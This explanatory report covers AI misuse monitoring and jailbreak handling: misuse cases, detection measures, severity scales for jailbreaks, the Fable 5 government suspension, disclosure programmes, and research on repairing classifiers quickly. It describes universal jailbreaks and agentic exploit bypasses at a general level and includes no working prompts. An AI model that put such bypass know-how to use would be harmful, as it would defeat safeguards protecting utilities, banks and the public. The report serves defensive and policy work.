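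The second case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading immunity. Such work can support vaccine research, but the planned site was a military institute. Anthropic investigated even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

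The request led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified governments and other affected AI developers. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

The operator returned within days of the ban and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers still reached Claude through services that kept no data. Anthropic was still banning related accounts when it published the case in September. The ban delayed the operator only briefly, although the block had worked and the investigation had exposed a much larger operation.

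In the third case, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign used only stolen API keys, so its requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole data that included records of party members and donors.

In a month, an automated attacker working at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run in AISI's test would have time for more than 45 such runs in a row. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report used less capable models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models among them, apart from one case of copying a model through its answers.

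### Missing records and returning users

These measures depend on records of past use, and the chikungunya platform hid its content by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires some retained data, along with information about accounts and institutions. A system like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing might meet part of this need without giving the developer access to every conversation.

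Some interfaces don't link one request to the next, even when monitoring is on. OpenAI describes this limit for a monitor that looks for unauthorized actions by the model itself, not misuse by users. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't combine them into a complete record or automatically pause the conversation, though it can still check each one and send an alert. A misuse monitor would have the same limit unless it could group requests by account or end user.

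A competitor may hold another part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that attackers may use different AI models at different stages. Each developer then sees only some of the steps. Sharing information helps, as when Anthropic uncovered an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

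Attackers often return after their accounts are banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news.

Anthropic tries to recognize returning operators by their behaviour. When it sees signs of abuse, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. But identity checks aren't decisive. One criminal group described in Anthropic's report had automated the creation of verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces.

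### Privacy and wrongly flagged defenders

Storing conversations for investigators means storing those of innocent people too. Prompts can contain medical details, trade secrets or unpublished research, and anyone who steals the stored records gets all of it. Linking accounts also intrudes on privacy, because it can connect work that a person had good reason to keep separate.

Monitoring also intrudes on people whom no classifier has flagged. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. The search had some value because it turned up work with notable dual-use potential, but most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science by people who had done nothing alarming.

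Developers can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by having software read conversations before employees do, limiting how long they keep full conversations, and recording each time an employee opens one. They could also delete conversations sooner if they kept an inventory like Isak and Dressman's, but a user who wanted to challenge a mark would then no longer have the evidence.

Defenders have particular reason to worry, because penetration testers do chain exploits and move between machines inside a network. OpenAI's main answer is trusted access, which doesn't help the independent researchers left out of the higher tiers.

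A user's location can be easier to establish than their purpose. In two toxin research cases, Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, which gave it a clear basis for acting without proof of bad intent. But a researcher doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken those rules.

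### Measuring whether monitoring works

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. It can rise because monitoring has improved, because there are more attackers, or because the developer has become less careful to avoid banning innocent users. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

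Several other measures would be more useful, though each can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time from first misuse to detection | Leaves out campaigns that nobody detected |
| Time from detection to closing the last linked account | Looks short if investigators miss some accounts |
| Share of cases found internally | Looks high if outsiders have little chance to find any |
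| Share of flagged accounts that reviewers confirm | Rises if the developer flags only the most obvious cases |
| Time until a banned operator returns | Counts only the returns that the developer notices |
| Share of traffic that the developer can monitor | Doesn't show how well it monitors that traffic |

Of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September report, the company found seven (78%) through its own detection or investigations and two through outside tips. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so 78% isn't a reliable estimate for all misuse. Similarly, a month of activity on stolen keys is only one data point about time to detection. Developers would need to publish their median and longest detection times to show whether they are improving.

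Outside tips can also help estimate how much monitoring misses. If outsiders report 20 campaigns and the developer had already found 12 of them, its monitoring probably catches about 60% of campaigns of that kind. But outsiders mostly notice campaigns that leave public traces, so the estimate might not apply to someone quietly developing an exploit.

A developer can test whether monitoring catches those quieter cases by planting some. Testers could take the ten routine requests that together prepare an attack on a water company, spread them over several weeks and accounts, and record when monitoring connects them. If it caught 15 of 20 such campaigns, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 91%. The developer should also plant legitimate penetration tests to measure how many defenders the same settings would restrict or ban.

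## Handling a reported bypass

Developers find some bypasses through monitoring and learn of others from outsiders, such as independent researchers, customers or other companies' security teams. They have to decide how seriously to take a report before they know much about the bypass. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a report about Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

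### From the report to a decision

Suppose a researcher reports a method that got a model to produce a working exploit for a water company's pump controllers.

Someone at the developer has to read each bypass report promptly. Anthropic announced in June that it was creating a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. A useful report contains the full prompts and answers, the model version, the type of account and the number of attempts. The researcher needs a secure way to send these details, because they could help an attacker as much as the developer, and an acknowledgement that they arrived.

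Staff then try to reproduce the result. Many jailbreaks work only some of the time, so a few failures prove little. If this one works once in ten attempts, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and staff would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it work. They should also use the same kind of account as the researcher. If the researcher has trusted access that covers exploit writing, the model was supposed to comply, so there is no bypass.

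Next, staff test how broadly the method works by trying it on other equipment, other kinds of attack and longer tasks. They also send the plain request, without the jailbreak, to weaker models to see whether attackers could already get the exploit elsewhere, and try the full jailbreak on other companies' models to find out who else needs to know about it. Stored conversations may reveal whether anyone has already used the method, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

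The developer can now rate the severity and choose a response. CNAS lists four changes to a model's safeguards or availability, from a patch to a shutdown. For the pump report, the choice might look like this.

| Response | When it would fit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the jailbreak | The method works only on a few similar requests | Some extra false positives |
| Correct the safeguards more broadly | Variants keep getting through | More engineering time and more false positives |
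| Limit the capability to verified users | The method restores most of the model's ability and a fix is weeks away | Unverified defenders lose that help |
| Cut off public access | Attackers are using the method on real utilities and nothing milder stops them | Everyone loses the model |

CNAS adds that the government can help likely targets protect themselves. A warning to water companies, for example, would be especially useful if the fix were slow. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Its June plan sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

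The developer also has to tell those who can act on the problem. In this case, they include the controllers' manufacturer, which has a flaw to fix, and any AI company whose model is vulnerable to the same method. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards independently. The law also sets reporting deadlines for some incidents.

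The developer can close the report once a deployed fix stops both the reported method and its known variants. It should tell the researcher how it rated the jailbreak, what it changed and what they may publish. If it decides to change nothing, it should explain why, so the researcher can dispute the decision. It should also keep the reported prompts, because a jailbreak that was harmless on one model may be dangerous on a more capable successor.

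### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

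The rater scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same help from other tools, including weaker models | The output is at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
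| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works with one prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

A bypass can score high on capability gain in the table and low on ease of weaponization, because the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at using language models. An example is a method that takes an expert prompter a week but yields exploits few security experts could write.

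The rater adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

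Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. For example, if one more point on any axis triples the danger, a jailbreak that scores two points higher for breadth and one point higher for ease is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. A zero for breadth then means that the attacker gets one target, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

But when capability gain is zero, Anthropic stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. If the jailbroken model gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, it adds no harm, however many people use the method and however easy it is. Without this rule, the SQL injection example could score high for being easy and public, and outrank a secret method for finding unknown flaws in browsers.

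The rule depends heavily on one judgement, though, and a rater who overlooked savings in time and cost could give a dangerous jailbreak a score of zero.

After the addition, the developer can raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
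- The developer has no way to mitigate the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unresolved ones.

A one-way rule is sensible when companies rate jailbreaks of their own products. A low rating saves a developer work and embarrassment, and someone under pressure can always find a reason why a high score overstates the danger. But the developer also assigns the four scores, so it could be lenient there instead. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. To override the expert, a developer would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

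A jailbreak can score zero on the discoverability axis because a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, even if that person found it in an afternoon. Someone else could still find it, so raters would do better to score how hard the method was to find.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, a broader industry group, took up the idea and proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS, the standard scores for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum's members include OpenAI and Anthropic, so a shared scale could make ratings comparable between direct competitors.

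### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the same model behaviour can get different ratings at different times. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a vast number of programs used, and it let attackers take control of servers.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021 when no other tool could, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain. But it would score zero for breadth if it found no other flaws, and zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher kept it secret. The total could be modest even though the flaw threatened servers all over the world. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case because it applies even when the method is narrow or unreliable.

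If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner can find it too. The rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. The same finding could have received a higher rating before scanners could detect Log4Shell. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison, so that people can later tell whether it still applies.

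### The axes proposed at CNAS

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and they overlap a good deal with Anthropic's. CNAS wants government agencies to use its axes, whereas Anthropic's scale is mainly for developers to rate findings and explain them to others.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
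| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| Does it work for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task? | None | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion |
| How many people can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth, one of the CNAS axes, would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked on single answers within a few hours and on some agentic steps about two days later. An official using the CNAS axes would have recorded a clear change for the worse, but Anthropic's scale would reflect it only indirectly, through the other scores. Long autonomous tasks are also where the newest models differ most from older ones, so attackers whose jailbreak can't support such tasks still can't use much of the dangerous capability.

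CNAS's universality axis also covers more than Anthropic's breadth, because it includes jailbreaks that work in several fields, such as hacking and biology. But CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to act immediately.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

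At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

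Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a bypass, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

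The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and feared that hostile actors would get past the model's guardrails. It had some reason to worry, because Anthropic itself said the underlying model was better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws. AISI had also already shown that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could become more powerful in two days. On 12 June nobody could be sure how far the reported method reached, and a pause would be easier to reverse than an attack on a bank.

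Those are good reasons for a few days' pause while experts checked the report. They don't justify an order based on nationality, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Limiting Fable 5's cyber answers to verified users would have addressed the risk more directly and let everyone else keep using the model for ordinary work.

By 15 June, cybersecurity experts were also urging the government to lift the ban (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same work, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers anything they needed.

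Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. Its retests showed that weaker models could reproduce both the flaws and the exploit in Amazon's report, which supported its main argument. On the CJS scale, that would mean no capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale with this dispute fresh in mind, so a critic might suspect it of choosing a rule that settled the argument in its favour, but the SQL injection example is still a good reason to have the rule.

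Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, mentioned vulnerabilities but no exploit. On 30 June, it acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called this routine defensive work inside its safety margin, but under the policy it published in July, Fable 5's safeguards should block automatic exploit generation. Although the result was available elsewhere, the safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to block.

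The government's testers at CAISI seem to have been closer to Anthropic's view. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but Anthropic reports that CAISI praised the safeguards whose failure had led to the ban.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the little that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic published no figure for variants of the technique.

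The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic didn't say how much more. The company sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The fix therefore probably did little to hinder attackers, while interrupting defenders and ordinary programmers more often. It did give the government a concrete change to test, and it blocked a method that might have revealed something worse in better-protected software. By September Anthropic was again letting Fable's successor look for vulnerabilities.

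On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that Poireault describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

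Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was ready, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time went to engineering and how much to negotiations. The two sides also began with little trust. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Still, Anthropic had good reason to settle, since it had federal contracts and a planned stock market listing to protect.

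CNAS concludes that the government needs a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on models from across the industry, rate them and decide what to make public. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. In June, such a team could have started by running Amazon's examples on publicly available models. That would probably have taken days, and officials would have known before issuing the order that much weaker models could do the same.

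### Where researchers can report, and what they can publish

Amazon's researchers could get the government's attention, but an independent researcher may struggle to get a reply from the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the main reporting routes as of August.

| Route | Who can use it | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, without pay or a non-disclosure agreement | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
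| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bounty | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, bounty for the same four fields | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Nobody, because their disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks or don't exist | No agreed terms |

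Anthropic runs the route in the first row through HackerOne and explicitly lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. It is unclear whether participants in the two bounties can do that, so one company may fix a jailbreak while its competitors remain exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure after the June ban, not because cyber jailbreaks are more dangerous.

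Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because addressing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method or find out whether anyone had acted. They also dispute Google's reason, since some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair in June suggests that a narrow jailbreak, at least, needn't take long to block.

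SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid engaging with reports because a record of a known danger could help somebody sue them for negligence. An understaffed safety team would also explain the silence. Both writers have a stake in the matter, since they look for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers.

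One reason to publish a bypass is honesty, since developers like to advertise how well their safeguards resist attack and a permanent non-disclosure agreement lets them hide the failures. Publication also gives researchers credit, which matters more when nobody pays them, and a fixed publication date puts pressure on the developer to finish the repair. Researchers who can't publish through an official route may post their findings on social media or sell them.

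The case against publishing a jailbreak is that an attacker may be able to paste it straight into a model. Even after the developer has fixed it, it may work on other companies' models, or attackers may find a variant that gets past the fix. Trajectory Labs, for example, needed only five days to adapt one of its methods to Fable 5's launch safeguards. But publishing after a fix is in one respect safer than it is for ordinary software, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can protect every user at once, while a software patch protects only the people who install it.

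Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. This seems right for most jailbreaks, because the public can learn that a safeguard failed, how badly and for how long without learning how to repeat the attack.

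Software security researchers traditionally gave companies a few months before publishing a flaw. That may be a reasonable time for researchers to wait, but it is far too long to leave a bypass of AI safeguards unfixed. In the earlier worked example, the developer could tolerate only 13 days a year with broken safeguards.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round, rate them, alert all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process, though the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

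CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the NSA, which can draw on intelligence about attackers and coordinate across the government. But since June every developer has known that a single report can lead the government to restrict its best model, and some may become less willing to pass reports on. The government could reduce that reluctance by publishing in advance which responses it would consider at each severity level.

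## Repairing safeguards and keeping them current

A developer that has confirmed a bypass has to stop people from using it, often before anyone understands why it works. The quickest repairs are crude, so a dangerous bypass often needs a temporary fix for a few days while the developer builds a better one. Safeguards also need changes when nobody has broken them, because new models, new tools and better rival models all affect what a developer should block.

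### Four kinds of repair

The times below are rough estimates and vary with the bypass.

| Repair | Time | Computing | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary rule or restriction | Minutes to a day | Almost none | Few false positives if the rule is narrow, a great many if it covers a whole topic |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | Modest | Some extra false positives, which the developer can measure before release |
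| Retrained model | Weeks to months | Large | The model may refuse more in general |
| Change of policy or access | Hours to months | Little, but a lot of staff time | Unverified users lose some help and verified users keep it |

For the bypass that got a model to write exploits for a water company's pump controllers, a temporary rule could block messages that contain a distinctive phrase from the report. An attacker can get around that by changing the phrase. A rule that blocks every question about industrial controllers is much harder to get around, but it also keeps the engineers who maintain them from getting answers.

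Retraining a classifier doesn't change the model itself, so users get the same answers as before to any request the classifier allows. Anthropic's June repair of Fable 5 took less than three weeks, including the negotiations with the government. The biology update in August was larger and took several weeks.

Retraining the model can change its behaviour on any subject, so the developer has to repeat most of the safety tests. It usually makes sense to save this kind of repair for the next model.

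A developer can quickly move a capability into a programme for verified users if the programme already exists, but building one takes much longer. In July, Anthropic intended to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it could limit access to known good actors, and it added its Mythos models to the Cyber Verification Program only in October.

All of these repairs need the same few specialists. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. A developer that returns such staff to their old teams after a launch will respond more slowly to the first serious report.

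### Retraining a classifier from a few reports

Say the developer has three transcripts of the pump-controller bypass. A classifier trained on only those three could memorize them and learn nothing about the method. The developer has a language model write several hundred variants that apply the same method to other harmful goals, such as attacking a bank or a hospital. The developer also adds harmless requests that resemble the variants, including ordinary questions about pump controllers. Without these, the classifier might learn to block any request on the topic.

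Before training, the developer sets aside whole groups of variants for testing, such as every variant about banks, along with some that a different team wrote. Choosing test variants at random would leave near copies of them in the training data. The developer then trains the classifier and picks a threshold that keeps the rate of wrongful blocks roughly where it was.

The developer then runs regression tests, because training against a new bypass can weaken the protection against an old one. It reruns every known bypass in its collection several times, since many work only occasionally. The tests should also include harmless requests that earlier versions wrongly blocked, or the same complaints will return every few months.

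The developer also needs to run the new classifier on a large sample of real traffic without letting it block anything. If the old classifier blocks 0.05% of conversations and the new one would block 0.06%, the counts in 100,000 conversations are 50 and 60, a difference that could easily be chance. In 10 million conversations, the counts are 5,000 and 6,000, a difference too large to be chance.

Finally, the developer releases the classifier in stages, perhaps to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them, and watches for complaints and sudden rises in blocking. During this period, an attacker with several accounts can look for one that doesn't have the update yet, so the temporary rule should stay in place until every account has the new classifier.

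In September, Anthropic began blocking a common way of copying its models through their answers. The change would break some customers' software, so Anthropic applied it to new API accounts first and left existing accounts until later model releases. This left a longer gap in protection, which Anthropic accepted for a less urgent problem.

### The Rapid Response study

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues introduced the idea of training on generated variants of a few reported jailbreaks. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers put less effort into finding a perfect defence and more into noticing new jailbreaks and repairing safeguards quickly.

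To test this, they showed each defence a few successful attacks from each of six published jailbreak methods. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, both from the same methods and from altered versions the defence had never seen. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variants per method.

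| Repair | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | Blocks text that matches patterns written by a language model | Very good against the same method, much worse against altered versions |
| Retrained classifier | Trains the existing classifier on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts | Best against both |
| Simple new classifier | Sorts prompts by a numerical summary of their content | Also lost much of its effect on altered versions |
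| Examples for the classifier | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Lost less on altered versions |
| Added instruction | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralize the attack | Gained little from extra variants |

After seeing one example of each method, the retrained classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same methods by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. The pattern filter, which is close to the temporary rule described above, also cut the success rate of the original methods by a factor of more than 15 after one example. It was weak against altered versions, which is a good reason to replace such a rule within days.

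The generated variants accounted for much of the benefit. The retrained classifier let through about 12% of all attacks, original and altered, when trained without variants, and about 1.3% when trained with the maximum number. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less, with about 40% fewer attacks succeeding with the strongest model than with the weakest.

All five repairs increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the increase was smallest for the retrained classifier. This may be partly because the harmless prompts used to train and test it came from the same public collection. The original classifier had probably not been trained on that collection, so the retrained version had an advantage unrelated to jailbreaks.

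Peng and colleagues measured how many examples a repair needed, not how many hours it took. They also assumed that somebody had already noticed the attacks, and they didn't let attackers study the repaired system for gaps. They concede that fast repair may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do a lot of damage, a description that now fits the most serious cyber attacks.

Developers now use much the same cycle. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again. It had also used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and planned to keep searching after release. Anthropic's June classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts with the reported technique, which is close to the study's best result for unaltered methods. Anthropic published no result for variants of the technique, and the study's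 lower figure for altered versions suggests that this omission matters.

### Blocking a prompt and closing the weakness

A repair can block every prompt in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. The attacker then only has to find another prompt that exploits the same weakness, which is usually much easier than finding the first.

GPT-5.6 seems to have had this problem. According to Penligent, a security company that summarized the system card on its blog, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and didn't appear to make the model worse at them. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

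Several signs suggest that a repair has only blocked the prompt:

- The classifier stops 99% of the reported prompts but only 60% of the variants held back from training.
- It blocks harmless requests that share the reported prompt's wording or topic, so it has probably learned those instead of the method.
- The jailbreak works again as soon as testers switch off the new rule, because no other layer has improved.
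- The same method still works in another of the developer's products.
- A similar report arrives within days.

None of these is conclusive by itself. A similar report soon after a repair may only mean that the first report made other researchers curious. The held-back variants give the clearest evidence, and someone who didn't build the repair should write at least some of them.

Some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly, which is one reason to rate a jailbreak higher on Anthropic's draft severity scale. If a jailbreak depends on something the model needs for ordinary work, limiting the dangerous capability to verified users may be the only fast response that keeps the model useful.

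### What faster repairs achieve

Imagine that after each repair, 30 quiet days pass before somebody finds another bypass, which then takes three days to repair. The safeguards are open for three days in every 33, or 9% of the time. If Q is the number of quiet days and R the number of days a bypass stays open, the share of time that the safeguards are open is

R / (Q + R).

| Quiet days | Days open | Share of time open | Days open per year |
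|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 9.1% | 33 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 4.8% | 17 |
| 60 | 3 | 4.8% | 17 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 137 |

Halving the repair time lowers the share to about 5%, exactly the same effect as doubling the time attackers need to find a new bypass. Which is easier depends on the developer. One that needs two days to get a repair approved can probably cut a day from that process more easily than it can make its classifiers twice as hard to beat.

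In the last row, repairs block only the reported prompt, and attackers find a variant after five days. If each repair takes three days, the safeguards are open more than a third of the time. A thorough repair that took six days and then kept attackers out for 30 would leave the safeguards open 17% of the time, so a faster repair can be worse if it is less thorough. A developer can avoid choosing between speed and thoroughness with a temporary rule that takes effect within half a day and holds until the thorough repair is ready, as in the fourth row.

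In the earlier worked example, where a month's failure nearly doubled the year's harm, the developer could tolerate 13 days a year with a working bypass. If 30 days passed between closing one bypass and the next one appearing, the developer would have to close each within about 27 hours, including the time before anyone notices it. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that even 27 hours is long enough for some attacks.

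### New models and new tools

Developers can plan for many changes, such as having to retrain activation classifiers for each new model. They can reuse the stored conversations and labels, but they have to run the conversations through the new model to record its activations. Repairs also take more work because each model needs its own classifier. If a developer sells five models that share a weakness their activation classifiers should catch, it has to retrain five classifiers.

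Safeguards on old models need updating for as long as customers can use those models. Pogorelec reports that the cyber requests Fable 5.2 blocks still go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was already using for this in June. If attackers learn to get more out of Opus 4.8, Fable's stricter classifiers will send their blocked requests to a model they know how to exploit.

New tools give a model new ways to cause the same harm. A model that refuses to explain an attack in text might still carry it out through a series of innocent-looking commands once it has a computer to use. To prepare its models for this, OpenAI has added simulated work environments to its cyber training since GPT-5.5, and it bases the newer ones on real use.

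Something similar may soon happen in biology. Around the start of September, Anthropic previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment directly. That calls for reconsidering what the biology safeguards should block, even if the model's knowledge of biology hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's changes from February to September 2026

In February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* identifies the February model as GPT-5.3 Codex, which specialized in coding, and dates the launch of GPT-5.4 to 5 March.

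| Date | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3 Codex | First cyber safeguards for a model at the High level |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 | Similar safeguards on a general-purpose model |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | Targeted red teaming of advanced cyber and biology abilities |
| By August | GPT-5.6 | Activation classifiers and better coverage of universal jailbreaks |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Much stronger refusal training and a stricter mode for risky accounts |

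The April entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which also mentions feedback from nearly 200 early partners. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

OpenAI concentrated on the systems around the model for GPT-5.6 and put more work into the model itself for Astra. Its tests of the models without those systems are consistent with this.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
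|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing cyber jailbreaks | 57% | 59% | 91.5% |
| Responding safely to the most severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Not refusing harmless biology requests | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

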